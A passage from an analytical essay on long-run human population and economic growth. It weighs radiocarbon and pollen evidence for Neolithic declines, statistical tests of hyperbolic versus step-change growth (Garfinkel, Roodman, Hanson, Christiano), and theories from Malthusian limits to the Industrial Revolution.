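| Scania (southern Sweden) | First boom ends about 3480 BC | Peaks about 3100 BC |
| Northern Germany | No significant boom | After about 3100–3000 BC |

In both the Paris Basin and the Danish islands, the radiocarbon curve drops shortly before the forest regrows. The first series of burials at Bury also ends at about the same time. This agreement is good evidence that the fall in the number of dates reflects a real fall in human activity.

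The other two regions fit less well. In Scania, the boom ended almost four centuries before forest regrowth peaked, which is a long delay even allowing for the time a forest takes to grow. The radiocarbon sample there is small, so the boom's timing may be wrong. In northern Germany, tomb building stopped and open land shrank, but the radiocarbon curve shows no significant boom beforehand. More radiocarbon dates and more closely dated pollen cores could probably settle both cases.

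Pollen can't show how many people left or died, because forest would also return if the same number of farmers kept fewer cattle or worked smaller fields more intensively. Researchers who date the decline in central Europe to 3300–2950 BC combined environmental evidence with summed radiocarbon curves, so their result can't serve as an independent check on those curves.

### Exhausted land and early plague

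One proposed cause of the decline is that farmers cleared forests and exhausted the soil, so the land could support fewer people. Another is disease, which could spread more easily once people lived close to animals and to one another. Both may have contributed, since hungry people are more vulnerable to infection. Migrants from the south and from the eastern steppe may have moved into land that the decline had already emptied. In Scandinavia, people with steppe ancestry replaced the farmers almost completely.

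The strongest evidence for disease comes from Swedish and Danish tombs. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) reports DNA from the plague bacterium in 18 of 108 people. The true share may be higher, because similar tests miss most known medieval victims. At one site, the disease spread three times within about 120 years. In one branch of a family there, infections were concentrated in the last two generations.

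Still, survivors buried all these people, and the ages at death don't suggest a catastrophe. Related strains later circulated across Eurasia for more than 2,000 years without markedly reducing Bronze Age populations. Seersholm and colleagues conclude only that plague could have contributed to the decline. The case for plague is even weaker at Bury, where it turned up in 3 of the 74 people tested from before the gap and 1 of the 51 from after it. The earlier cases weren't concentrated in the last generations before the gap.

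The Lake Baikal study supports the idea that early plague could kill, but casts doubt on whether farming was to blame for it. Macleod and colleagues found plague bacteria in 18 of 46 foragers from four cemeteries, with the earliest cases dating to about 5,500 years ago. At the two cemeteries with several cases, unusually many of the dead were children, especially those aged about 8 to 11. The foragers had no farm animals or crowded villages, and probably caught the disease from wild marmots. Their way of life continued for many centuries afterwards, so even deadly outbreaks didn't necessarily cause a lasting collapse.

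By then plague was already widespread. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* reports cases from western Russia to Lake Baikal between about 5,700 and 5,300 years ago. *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers* reports another case, in a woman from a farming community on the Swedish island of Gotland who died between 3490 and 3110 BC. To show that plague caused the population decline, researchers would therefore need to show that infections rose just before it in the places that lost the most people, not only that plague was present at the time.

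More genomes from the last burials in many tombs could test this, though not conclusively. As Seersholm and colleagues point out, a severe epidemic might leave almost no trace in a tomb if the victims were buried elsewhere or nobody survived to bury them, so a low infection rate like the one at Bury can't rule out plague. More samples could more easily show whether the change in ancestry at Bury happened across the whole Paris Basin, which has many other communal graves from the same period.

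## Testing for acceleration before 1800

Regional evidence can't show how world population grew, because losses in one place may coincide with gains in another. A more direct test is to fit the equation growth rate = a × P^b, where P is population, to estimates of world population from before the industrial era. If b is above 0, growth was accelerating long before the industrial revolution.

### Estimating the growth exponent

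Ben Garfinkel ran this test on the older compiled estimates. He started in 10,000 BC and added one date at a time, re-estimating b at each step. The estimate was not significantly above 0 until the data reached about 1750, though it was significantly below 1. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* gives a confidence interval for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 using the data up to 1700.

This counts against the strict version of Kremer's theory, in which b is 1, but is much weaker evidence against milder acceleration. In Kremer's figures, world population rose 85-fold between 5000 BC and 1500, so if b were 0.5, growth would be nine times faster at the end of that period than at the start. Garfinkel's interval includes both 0.5 and 0, which would mean no acceleration.

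Because the dates are unevenly spaced, he also weighted each growth rate by the length of the interval it covers. The estimate of b was then significantly above 0 for most of the period, though still below 1. This result came mainly from one observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. That interval gets 43% of the weight because it covers 43% of the time between 10,000 BC and 1700, but its growth rate is based on two of the least reliable figures in the series. Without it, b was again not significantly above 0 until roughly the industrial revolution. There is a good case for leaving it out, because most people were still foragers then. A single jump in the growth rate at the start of farming would also produce slow growth in that interval and faster growth afterwards.

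Any sample that includes the industrial revolution has the same problem. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows at a steady 2% a year. Growth never accelerates within either period, but a regression on the whole series finds b significantly above 0, because the low growth rates all occur when the population is small and nearly all the high ones occur when it is larger.

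A step change in the growth rate can also produce an exponent close to 1. Suppose growth is 0.04% a year until 1700, when the population is typically 50 million, and 1% a year afterwards, when it is typically 2 billion. Growth is then 25 times as fast in a population 40 times as large, which gives an exponent of ln(25)/ln(40), or 0.87. Kremer's exponent of about 1 for the full period up to 1990 therefore does little to distinguish a hyperbola from a step change.

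Garfinkel also fitted curves directly to the population figures. From 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution, an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbola with b equal to 1. When he included 10,000 BC, both curves fitted about equally badly.

Other population figures can show a different pattern of growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds roughly exponential growth of about 0.036% a year from 10,000 to 3000 BC, then faster-than-exponential growth, which switches to a still faster pattern around 1693. Starting from 4.5 million people, the early rate gives about 55 million by 3000 BC. That is four times the 14 million in McEvedy and Jones's atlas, where growth speeds up sharply over the same seven thousand years. Garfinkel puts little weight on his own regressions because he thinks many of the figures are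 close to armchair guesses, and Guinnane judged the atlas similarly.

Paul Christiano thought regressions on growth rates were the wrong tool because they are so sensitive to noise. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, he suggested comparing a few widely spaced dates instead. If growth between AD 1 and 1700 was fivefold, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes happened. But he accepted that the argument depends on the figure for AD 1. If growth between AD 1 and 1500 was only twofold, the same rate would have produced about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is plausible. Garfinkel replied that one unusually fast millennium might be chance, so a test has to allow for noise.

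### A thesis based on radiocarbon dates

Radiocarbon dates don't depend on McEvedy and Jones's guesses. Garfinkel judged the radiocarbon data from published graphs and summary statistics, and expected a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz to supersede most of his own writing on it. Lintz, who had worked with him on the project, then wrote a master's thesis that used radiocarbon data to test Kremer's claim that more people lead to faster growth.

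In a short summary of the thesis, Lintz reports that the relationship doesn't seem to hold. Populations grew in a few jumps, with a lot of stagnation, and showed no clear long-run pattern until the past few hundred years. Lintz gives the example of China, where the population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after the Neolithic transition.

Lintz says that illness and a part-time job left too little time for the thesis, and that much of it was written in a rush towards the end. Lintz knew of errors that still needed fixing but remembered them as mostly minor, and believed that the main results held. The summary gives no estimate of b and no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the thesis rules out mild acceleration or only the strict version of Kremer's theory.

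The result also has limits that better execution wouldn't remove. Radiocarbon dates are a poor guide to population after about AD 950, so they can't show when the recent acceleration began. In Kremer's theory, a region's growth also depends on potential inventors far outside it, so its growth could be unrelated to its own population even if the theory were right. The theory would be harder to reconcile with a region that stayed in contact with a growing world for thousands of years but never grew any faster.

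### Shocks that affect later growth

Kremer and Garfinkel both allowed for noise by adding ordinary random errors to a smooth relationship. Roodman objects that this ignores the after-effects of each shock. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a shock that changes its size also changes its later growth. With an exponent of 0.55, a plague that cuts output by 20% lowers the growth rate by about 12%, so the economy falls further behind the path it would have followed. A lucky discovery has the opposite effect. Over centuries, these after-effects greatly widen the range of possible outcomes, especially at the top.

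Roodman's model builds this in by adding a small random shock at every moment. Roughly,

growth rate = a × Y^b + d + random shock

Y is world output, and d is a constant that allows for steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge. A fourth parameter sets the size of the shocks. Roodman borrowed mathematics from finance that gives an exact formula for the probability of each future level of output, given the present one. He could then search for the four parameter values that made the recorded sequence of outputs most likely.

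Roodman tested his method on simulated histories with a known exponent of 0.55. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. His method was bound to do well because the histories came from his own model, but the gap shows how much precision a researcher can lose by ignoring after-effects.

Roodman got his exponent of 0.55 from 35 estimates of actual world output since 10,000 BC, and could firmly reject exponential growth. World population data gave 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate. Longer or more detailed output series gave values from 0.43 to 0.63. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar range, equivalent to an exponent between 0.5 and 0.75.

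All of these samples include the industrial era, so they are open to Garfinkel's objection. Roodman's test rejects a constant growth rate throughout history, but a step change in the rate would lead to the same rejection.

One of his robustness checks suggests that this matters. To allow for errors in the early figures, he raised them by a factor of about 2.7 in 10,000 BC, 2.1 in AD 1 and 1.4 in 1500. This weakens the acceleration before 1500. In the original figures, output grew 2.1 times as fast between AD 1 and 1500 as it had before, but in the raised figures only 1.5 times as fast. Yet the estimated exponent rose from 0.55 to 0.62, so it seems to depend mostly on the contrast between pre-industrial and modern growth.

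Roodman also used the model to simulate history from 10,000 BC. The economic take-off came before 3000 BC in one of 20 runs, and in others it had not come by AD 5000. This range is so wide that the date of the industrial revolution can hardly contradict the model, though the growth rates before and after it can.

For each date, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations that started in 1700, which gives a p-value of about 0.1 if very low outcomes count as equally surprising. This result alone would be mild evidence against the model. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included the earlier surge. If the 14 results were independent, as the model requires, there would be about a 1% chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile. The results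 since 1990 were all low. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman takes the nineteenth-century results as a strong sign that growth broke with the past.

His treatment of shocks may be part of the problem. To keep the mathematics solvable, he tied their size to the growth exponent, so they become larger as the economy grows. His fitted values imply a typical annual shock of about 1.5% of output in AD 1 and 10% in 2019. But in his data, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1% and 7%. The model also treats successive shocks as unrelated. Christiano prefers the model to a step change but agrees that this assumption is wrong, because stagnation is more likely after a stagnant period.

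### Hanson's growth modes

The main fitted alternative treats history as a few periods of exponential growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, models world output as a sum of separate economies. Each grows at its own constant rate from the beginning. A fast-growing economy is too small to notice at first, but eventually it overtakes the others. Hanson fitted four of them to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC:

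| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The model's average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. However, the model has eight parameters, because each mode has its own starting size and growth rate, while a simple hyperbola has at most three. The 1.8% error is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

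Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret, as it seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He preferred a version with three modes, whose doubling times are 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Two more parameters control how abruptly each mode replaces the last, so this version also has eight parameters, and it fits slightly better. Farming replaces hunting fairly sharply in this version, but the change to industry is so gradual that industry becomes the larger part only in 2020.

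The jumps are also gradual. In the four-mode version, farming takes about 5,500 years to go from 10% to 90% of the economy, so the world growth rate rises between about 7400 and 2000 BC, much as it would under hyperbolic growth. Even in the three-mode version, most of the change takes about 2,400 years, more than twice as long as any of the first farming booms in the European regions Shennan and colleagues studied.

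Roodman objects that Hanson's model lacks a theory. Taken literally, the model implies that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago and only had to grow large enough to measure. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become feasible only when the economy reaches a certain size. Growth would then depend on scale, as Kremer thought, but through occasional thresholds.

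The two fitted models imply quite different growth rates in the period between the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. This table gives the annual rate implied by each at several dates, using Hanson's four-mode version and leaving the random shocks out of Roodman's:

| Date | Hanson | Roodman |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 0.001% | 0.016% |
| 2000 BC | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| AD 1 | 0.08% | 0.16% |
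| 1000 | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| 1500 | 0.16% | 0.32% |

Between 2000 BC and AD 1000, the growth rate barely changes in Hanson's model and almost quadruples in Roodman's. In the output figures Roodman used, growth averaged 0.04% a year from AD 1 to 1000, about a quarter of the rate his equation implies for AD 1. Christiano considers this slow growth part of the main quantitative evidence against continuous acceleration, although he thinks the figures are too noisy to rely on.

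### Could the jumps be noise?

Christiano's broader objection is that a noisy, accelerating process also produces bursts and plateaus. He had fitted curves to simulated histories from several such processes, and he thought the radiocarbon curves looked typical of them. A researcher who can choose a break date and a separate growth rate on either side of it will often get a fit that looks convincing, even when the underlying process has no break. So a good fit of two exponentials to a region's curve is not much evidence for a step change.

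Christiano also pointed out that the supposed breaks come at different times in different places. Garfinkel replied that archaeologists usually link each surge to the start of intensive farming in that region, so the cause could be the same even though the dates differ. Christiano then asked whether "intensive agriculture" was defined independently of the surges, since people in most of these regions had farmed earlier without one. Garfinkel didn't know, and agreed that it would be suspicious if researchers chose the date after seeing the population curve. This is a serious difficulty because the possible starting dates for farming can be far apart. In northern China, for example, they span nearly five thousand years.

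Christiano also distrusted radiocarbon dates as a measure of growth at times when people were changing how they lived and what they made. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the dates were almost completely uninformative for choosing between steady acceleration and a step change. He thought the other datasets were probably uninformative.

A change in the way of life could more easily explain the curve's rise when farming arrives than its fall several centuries later, when people were still farming. Pollen from the Paris Basin and the Danish islands also points to a real decline in population, but hyperbolic growth with random variation can also include such declines.

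Christiano expected only the Chinese population series to provide evidence on its own. After averaging it over time and allowing for a reasonable amount of noise, he thought it too was compatible with continuous acceleration. He predicted that Roodman's model would fit the series better than a series of exponentials would, despite having fewer parameters, but he reported no formal comparison. Published estimates of China's population before 1500 differ enough to be compatible with either his interpretation or a long plateau.

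The disagreement is partly about which centuries provide the most evidence. Christiano thinks a growing economy has some chance of speeding up each time it doubles. In Roodman's figures, output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and eight times between 1500 and 2019. By that measure, the last five centuries provide slightly more evidence than the previous 11,500 years, and growth has clearly accelerated since 1500.

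Garfinkel accepts that growth accelerated but doubts that this helps to separate the theories, because a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. American crops also gave the Old World a one-off boost at the start of this period. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise treats the speed of modern growth as undisputed and compatible with either explanation. Garfinkel's position is stronger for testing what happened before industry. Christiano's way of counting is more relevant to forecasts, which depend on how often growth speeds up for any reason.

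### Data that could separate the theories

Roodman argued that without an explicit model of the noise, nobody can say how well any growth curve fits, since any mismatch could be attributed to random error. Garfinkel agreed and accepted Roodman's objection to testing whether b was 1. He had focused on 1 partly because radiocarbon graphs are too rough to distinguish 0 from a small positive exponent.

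He then proposed calling the data consistent with hyperbolic growth if b was not significantly below 0.5, given accurate population figures from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic model of shocks. His own interval for b ends at about 0.5, which is on the borderline.

The most useful data would come from the period after farming had spread and before industry. The atlas estimates that there were 27 million people in 2000 BC and 425 million in AD 1500. If these are right, a constant growth rate implies about 107 million people at the midpoint, 250 BC, while a smooth hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55 implies only about 66 million. The atlas's figure for 200 BC is 150 million, which is higher than either and would mean that growth slowed. That figure is too uncertain to count for much, but an estimate accurate to within 20% would be real evidence of whether growth accelerated.

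Even an exact figure for world population in 250 BC would leave some doubt, because random shocks could have moved the population well away from either path. A typical deviation would be roughly a quarter, by Roodman's estimates for population. Several regions with separate histories would be much more informative than one world series, since their shocks should partly cancel out.

Roodman considered fitting his model to separate regions before 1500 but found the data inadequate. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that its results would be nearly the same as the world's. For the Americas, the atlas gives population estimates for only seven dates between 10,000 BC and 1500. Radiocarbon dates could fill much of that gap, at least until about AD 950, if researchers can correct reliably for the loss of older material.

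The two theories predict different patterns across several such regions. After a step change, growth should surge once people come to depend on crops and then show no further upward trend. Under a noisy hyperbola, surges could come at any time, but average growth should keep rising over the millennia. For a fair test, researchers would have to date the dependence on crops from plant remains or diet before looking at the population curve. They would also need to give both models the same kind of shocks, so that neither fits better just because it is more flexible. Counts of dated houses would help check the population curves.

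## Explanations of long stagnation and sudden growth

A population that grows by 0.3% a year for four centuries and then shrinks by 1% a year for one century has grown by an average of 0.04% a year. It more than triples, then loses almost two thirds of its people, and ends about a fifth larger than it began. Ten such cycles take 5,000 years and multiply the population by about seven, much as steady growth of 0.04% would. A nearly flat record could therefore come from people who barely replaced themselves, or from people who multiplied quickly and then died in large numbers. An explanation has to account for what limited growth for so long and why that limit eventually weakened.

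### What keeps births and deaths in balance

Growth as slow as 0.04% a year is hard to maintain. Zahid and colleagues estimate that an increase from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman would double it. At 0.04% a year, each woman is replaced by about 1.01 daughters, so a 1% change in births, or in a girl's chance of living long enough to have children, would double the growth rate or reduce it to zero. The number of births per woman in prehistory is uncertain, but a 1% change would have this effect whatever the number was.

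Births and deaths can't have stayed this close for thousands of years by luck. The Malthusian explanation is that as a population grows, food per person falls, so more children die or couples marry later, and growth slows. This feedback can hold a population near a limit for millennia even when it is too slow to keep wages steady, as in England, where the population took more than a century to recover half its losses after a plague.

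Repeated disasters are the other possible explanation for the long stagnation. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, studied ten small-scale societies whose populations were growing by 1.6% a year on average. That growth would stop if either births fell from 6.0 to 3.8 per woman or life expectancy fell from about 35 years to 21. Ordinary variation between good and bad years made little difference. To stop growth in the average foraging group, it would have to be about 32 times as large as the variation between the societies in the sample.

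Gurven and Davison then simulated catastrophes. In their most severe version, child deaths rise fivefold and adult deaths twentyfold for a year. The table shows how often this would have to happen to the average foraging group to hold its long-run growth at zero:

| Births and deaths in ordinary years | Years between catastrophes |
|---|---|
| As in recent foraging groups | 21 |
| Five births per woman, deaths 15% higher | 92 |
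| Five births per woman, deaths 20% higher | 120 |
| Five births per woman, deaths 25% higher | 171 |
| Five births per woman, deaths 35% higher | 851 |

A catastrophe every 21 years is implausible. The worst documented parallel is the arrival of new diseases in Amazonia, where 117 epidemics killed about 30% of each affected population on average, and the fastest-growing groups in the sample have no record of anything comparable over the past century. A catastrophe every 120 years is more plausible. Gurven and Davison conclude that somewhat harsher ordinary conditions and occasional disasters together kept numbers down. Their calculation leaves out crowding, and if food supply also limited growth, fewer disasters would have been needed.

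A large population doesn't necessarily protect people from such crashes. *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (2025) points out that a drought, war or epidemic affects many people at once. If births and deaths were independent, a population 100 times larger would have a growth rate only a tenth as volatile. But if the correlation between individuals' outcomes is even 0.01, volatility can't fall below a tenth of its level for a single person, however large the population.

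### Carrying capacities that rise in steps

The simplest account of a surge followed by a plateau is that something raised the carrying capacity and people then filled the new space. In the standard equation,

growth rate = r × (1 − P/K)

In the logistic model, a population P grows at rate r when there is plenty of room and stops growing when it reaches the carrying capacity K. If r is 1% a year and better crops suddenly raise K tenfold, a population that had been at its old limit reaches 90% of the new one in about 440 years. After that it hardly grows until K rises again.

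This fits the speed of many early farming booms and the slow average growth around them. It also fits Tallavaara and Jørgensen's argument that long radiocarbon curves for foragers mostly trace carrying capacity. But in this equation the population approaches its limit smoothly, so a collapse needs a further cause, such as a fall in K or a delay before people feel the effects of overusing their land. If the only evidence that K rose is that the population rose, the reasoning is also circular, and the model will fit any history. Researchers need to estimate K from something else, such as rainfall, soils or crop yields.

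### Climate as the driver

Climate is an obvious possible cause of changes in K. The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed have built a model in which foragers stagnate almost all the time and a better climate occasionally sets off a burst of progress. People in the model improve their methods only for foods they already use. They ignore some foods because they are bad at harvesting them, so they don't get better at it. Dow and Reed call this a stagnation trap.

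If the climate improves and every plant and animal becomes more abundant, the population grows until so many people are gathering the familiar foods that a neglected one, such as wild grass seed, becomes worth gathering. People then get better at gathering it with practice. If the climate later returns to its old state, they may keep the new food and support a larger population than before the improvement. A general deterioration has no such benefit, since a smaller population has less reason to try new foods. But a deterioration that mainly harms the staple food can push people towards alternatives, provided they learn faster than their numbers fall.

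The model predicts zero growth for most of prehistory, as almost any theory would. Even 0.03% growth a year over the roughly 50,000 years that people have lived in Australia would turn 1,000 settlers into more than three billion. The model also suggests a different explanation for the growth that did occur. Simulations based on climate and the population densities of recent foragers put Europe's population at about 130,000 people 23,000 years ago, near the coldest part of the ice age, and 410,000 by 13,000 years ago. Under Kremer's model, better technology would explain that threefold rise, but a warmer climate could have produced it without new technology.

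Other evidence links forager numbers to climate. In the Bighorn Basin of Wyoming, Robert Kelly and colleagues found that the number of foragers fell by 45% for each degree of warming, though they couldn't tell how much of the decline came from people moving away.

A good climate was not sufficient for rapid growth. The warm period around 120,000 years ago was slightly hotter at its peak than the present one, but nobody farmed then. The present warm period began 11,700 years ago, yet *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that explosive growth from farming is hard to detect until several thousand years later. Dow and Reed can partly explain these differences, because people with different skills should respond differently to the same weather. But their model also assumes that there is a best possible way to harvest each food, which builds in stagnation, and that people never forget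 a method they have stopped using, which makes progress permanent. The model's fit to a record of plateaus is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Climate also poorly explains the booms and busts of early European farmers. In *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, Dániel Kondor and colleagues tested the climate explanation by simulating farming villages across Europe between 7000 and 3000 BC. They used reconstructed temperature and rainfall to estimate how much food each place could grow each year. A typical swing from high to low took about 500 years in the radiocarbon data but about 200 in the simulation, and the simulated swings were too small, even when the researchers doubled the effect of climate.

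Climate may matter more over longer periods. *Climate change and the population collapse during the “Great Famine”* reports that an equation whose carrying capacity is set by the long-run average temperature describes Europe's pre-industrial population quite well. The two results are compatible because fields recover quickly after a bad decade, while a colder century can keep the population low throughout.

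### War, exhausted soil and disease

Kondor and colleagues matched the radiocarbon record much more closely by adding war to their simulation. When a simulated village splits, some of its people look for a new home, and as the land fills up they increasingly attack occupied places. A village that wins may go on attacking its neighbours. Fighting therefore spreads when the land is crowded and continues for some time after the population has begun to fall. Because of this delay, the population rises and falls in cycles instead of levelling off. The simulated cycles were similar to the real ones in length and size.

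The model predicts that violence should peak near the start of each decline, and archaeologists have found evidence of massacres and fortified settlements from the period. But the model is less convincing as evidence for war in particular than for some force with a similar delay. An epidemic that spread between crowded villages and took decades to die out could produce a similar curve. The simulation also removes the losing village entirely, although in reality many of its people might flee to relatives.

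Kondor and colleagues report that in their separate work, soil exhaustion did not sustain repeated population cycles under a broad range of conditions realistic for temperate Europe. In such a cycle, farmers multiply, wear out their fields, decline in number and return once the land has recovered. Soil exhaustion could still cause a single decline or make an existing one worse. Evidence that disease caused a decline would need to show infections rising just before the population fell, and the plague evidence from European tombs doesn't yet do so.

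All three forces can explain why booms ended, but they do not explain why the population, which collapsed several times, usually recovered to a higher level than before.

### Ratchets among foragers

Ester Boserup's idea that crowding forces people to find better methods offers an answer. Combined with Malthus's theory, it describes a ratchet in which a population approaches its limit, food becomes less reliable, people change how they get it, and the limit rises. In *Radiocarbon data may support a Malthus-Boserup model of hunter-gatherer population expansion*, Freeman, Hard and colleagues (2021) applied this model to foragers in Texas. They proposed that the foragers switched from large game to plants and fish, which are more predictable and feed more people from the same area.

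The theory predicts that population will grow in a series of S-shaped waves, that each wave will have a higher ceiling than the last, and that none will begin until the one before has passed half its ceiling, when competition for food starts to slow growth. Freeman and colleagues fitted such waves to radiocarbon curves for central Texas and the coastal plain. Three waves fit the data best in both regions. In central Texas, the second wave was about eight times as large as the first, and the third was nearly three times as large as the second. The third grew by up to 0.3% a year without any farming.

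All three predictions held, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The fitted curve is a sum of waves that can only add people, so its ceiling has to rise with each wave. It also has nine adjustable parameters, yet it fits the trend only about as well as a simple exponential curve with two. The third wave began at almost the same time in both regions, around 3,300 cal BP, possibly because a change in climate affected both. Large earth ovens, which people used to cook wild bulbs in bulk, are better evidence for a ratchet. They became more common in central Texas in the middle of the Holocene and much more common later, so cooking methods changed along with population.

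It is unclear whether people under pressure have time to adapt. In a model by Cedric Puleston and colleagues, a society can go from plenty to scarcity within a generation. Freeman and colleagues reply that foragers learn every year how reliable their food is, so thirty years should be enough to notice a problem and begin trying alternatives.

*A model of long-term population growth with an application to Central West Argentina* finds that growth stops when people run out of untried improvements or can't detect that they are approaching a limit. The theory can therefore explain long stagnation, but this also makes it harder to refute, because it can fit either growth or its absence. Evidence about diet would test it better than population alone. If population pressure drives innovation, food should become scarcer or harder to get before people adopt new methods, whereas in Dow and Reed's model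 it often becomes more plentiful first.

### Larger populations with lost knowledge

Kremer's theory, in which more people produce more ideas, can accommodate some stagnation if societies also forget. Let δ be the share of useful knowledge lost each year. Then

growth rate of technology = g × P − δ

where g is research productivity per person. Technology improves only if the population is above δ/g. Suppose that threshold is 5 million people and δ is 0.05%. A connected population of 10 million improves its technology by 0.05% a year, while one of 4 million loses 0.01%. This could explain why small, isolated groups such as the Tasmanians lost skills while larger ones advanced.

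The threshold theory does not explain a plateau. Populations slightly above the threshold grow and those slightly below it shrink, so nothing holds numbers level for thousands of years. A long plateau also requires repeated setbacks or a separate limit on food. *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* combines these elements in one model. Knowledge raises the carrying capacity, new ideas arrive at random and more often in dense populations, and some knowledge is lost because each generation passes on only part of what it knew. At many parameter settings, the simulated population collapses.

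*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* finds that populations that had been through more downturns coped better with later ones, and speculates that survivors learned more about their land and passed that knowledge on. If so, a collapse could leave a region better prepared for growth than expected from Kremer's basic equation, in which growth is slower until the population recovers.

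### Slow change that ends in a take-off

Oded Galor and several co-authors developed unified growth theory to explain both stagnation and modern growth with a single model. In the version Galor published with David Weil in 2000, technology improves faster when there are more people and when they are better educated. Parents choose between having more children and educating the ones they have. Schooling is worthwhile only when technology is changing quickly, because educated people adapt better to new methods.

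For most of history in this model, technological progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile. Extra output supports a larger population, so income per person stays near subsistence. But the growing population gradually speeds up progress. Once progress passes a threshold, parents begin to educate their children, educated children improve technology faster, and schooling becomes still more valuable. Incomes then grow rapidly without any outside shock. Population growth first rises, because families can afford more children, and later falls as parents spend more on each child.

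The theory explains well why people responded to modern incomes by having fewer children, which Kremer's simplest model leaves out. Its weak point is timing, because English children did not have to attend school until 1880, more than a century after industrialisation began. Supporters reasonably answer that schooling mattered mainly in the second phase of industrialisation, but then something else has to explain the first phase.

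The model also explains less about prehistoric population plateaus than its name suggests, because its long stagnation is in income per person. Population growth should gradually accelerate throughout, as in Kremer's theory, so several thousand years without a rising trend are a problem for both.

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model avoids that problem. Its economy can use a traditional method that depends on land or a modern one that doesn't. Both improve at constant rates from the start, but nobody adopts the modern method until it becomes profitable. Population grows at a constant rate before the switch, and growth then rises sharply without a sudden advance in knowledge. However, Hansen and Prescott assume that technology keeps improving, so their model can't explain where the improvements came from.

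### The Industrial Revolution as a one-off transition

Many economic historians look for causes particular to eighteenth-century Britain. In Robert Allen's account, which Garfinkel summarises in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, expanding trade networks created a boom in English manufacturing, especially textiles, and pushed up wages. Britain also had large and accessible coal reserves. High wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to develop coal-burning machines that saved labour, and an unusually literate and numerate workforce helped to build them. Later improvements made the machines profitable elsewhere.

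Earlier societies might not have industrialised even if they had clever inventors, because labour is cheap in a Malthusian economy and a machine that replaces workers saves little money. A few other countries had reached wages similar to England's before, but their energy was not as cheap. The English evidence of slow population growth supports the part of the argument that says wages could stay high. If population had adjusted quickly, extra workers would soon have brought wages back down.

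A related explanation is that reliance on organic energy limited pre-industrial growth. Before coal, people got heat mostly from wood and work mostly from human and animal muscle, so fuel and fodder competed with food for the same land. Better farming could raise the limit on output but not remove it, so on this view growth would tend to slow as output neared the limit, whatever people invented. Coal provided industry with heat, and later motion, while using hardly any farmland.

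Coal came too late to explain all of the acceleration. Garfinkel agrees that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, and attributes the earlier surge largely to trade and American crops. Paul Christiano replied that if growth had already sped up before the supposed tipping point, the earlier change most needs explaining. He also noted that many industries sped up without fossil fuels.

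Garfinkel and Christiano disagree more sharply about how many causes a sudden change can have. Garfinkel listed seven ways in which modern economies differ from farming ones, including energy, transport, education, institutions and organised research. Christiano argued that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, because unrelated causes would arrive at different times and produce a gradual rise. Garfinkel answered that one change may have set off another, though he never found the historical accounts of that chain quite satisfying. He also pointed to modern countries whose growth surged once a single obstacle, such as bad government, disappeared. These cases show that an obstacle can hold back growth for a long time, but those countries could borrow existing technology from elsewhere, which eighteenth-century Britain largely couldn't do.

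*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* disputes that the Industrial Revolution was unique. It finds that in most prehistoric surges, as in industrialising countries, growth rates rose and then fell as population increased. It proposes that fossil fuels strengthened the same feedback between people and innovation. Similar curves are only modest evidence of a similar cause, since almost any growth that starts slowly and ends at a limit has this shape.

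### Flat output and new ideas

Most of these explanations rely on the Malthusian claim that better technology led to more people and not to lasting gains in income. Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries is the best-known test of this claim. Their income data cover only 31 countries in 1500, 26 in 1000 and 29 in AD 1. Among the 31 countries in the 1500 sample, a 1% longer history of farming went with a population density 1.34% higher and an income 0.16% higher. The income figure was not distinguishable from zero, but its margin of error is wide enough that a country with twice as long a history of farming could have been about a third richer.

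To check that early farming caused the higher density, they used the number of plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region, which affected when farming began but probably had little direct effect on population thousands of years later. With this method, the estimated effect on density in 1500 rose to 2.08%. They also found that in countries whose technology had improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1, population grew more over the next thousand years, but income did not.

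The main density results use McEvedy and Jones's atlas, so they are open to Guinnane's objection that the atlas often infers population from a view of the economy. Ashraf and Galor got similar results with Maddison's population figures, but Maddison relied heavily on the atlas for the centuries before 1500. Using wild species removes the effect of random errors, but if McEvedy and Jones assumed that old farming regions must have been crowded, their errors would correlate with the wild species too. The test of changes over time has a similar weakness, because the populations of so many countries in the atlas exactly double between AD 1 and 1000. The income result depends less on the atlas but is too imprecise to support the argument by itself.

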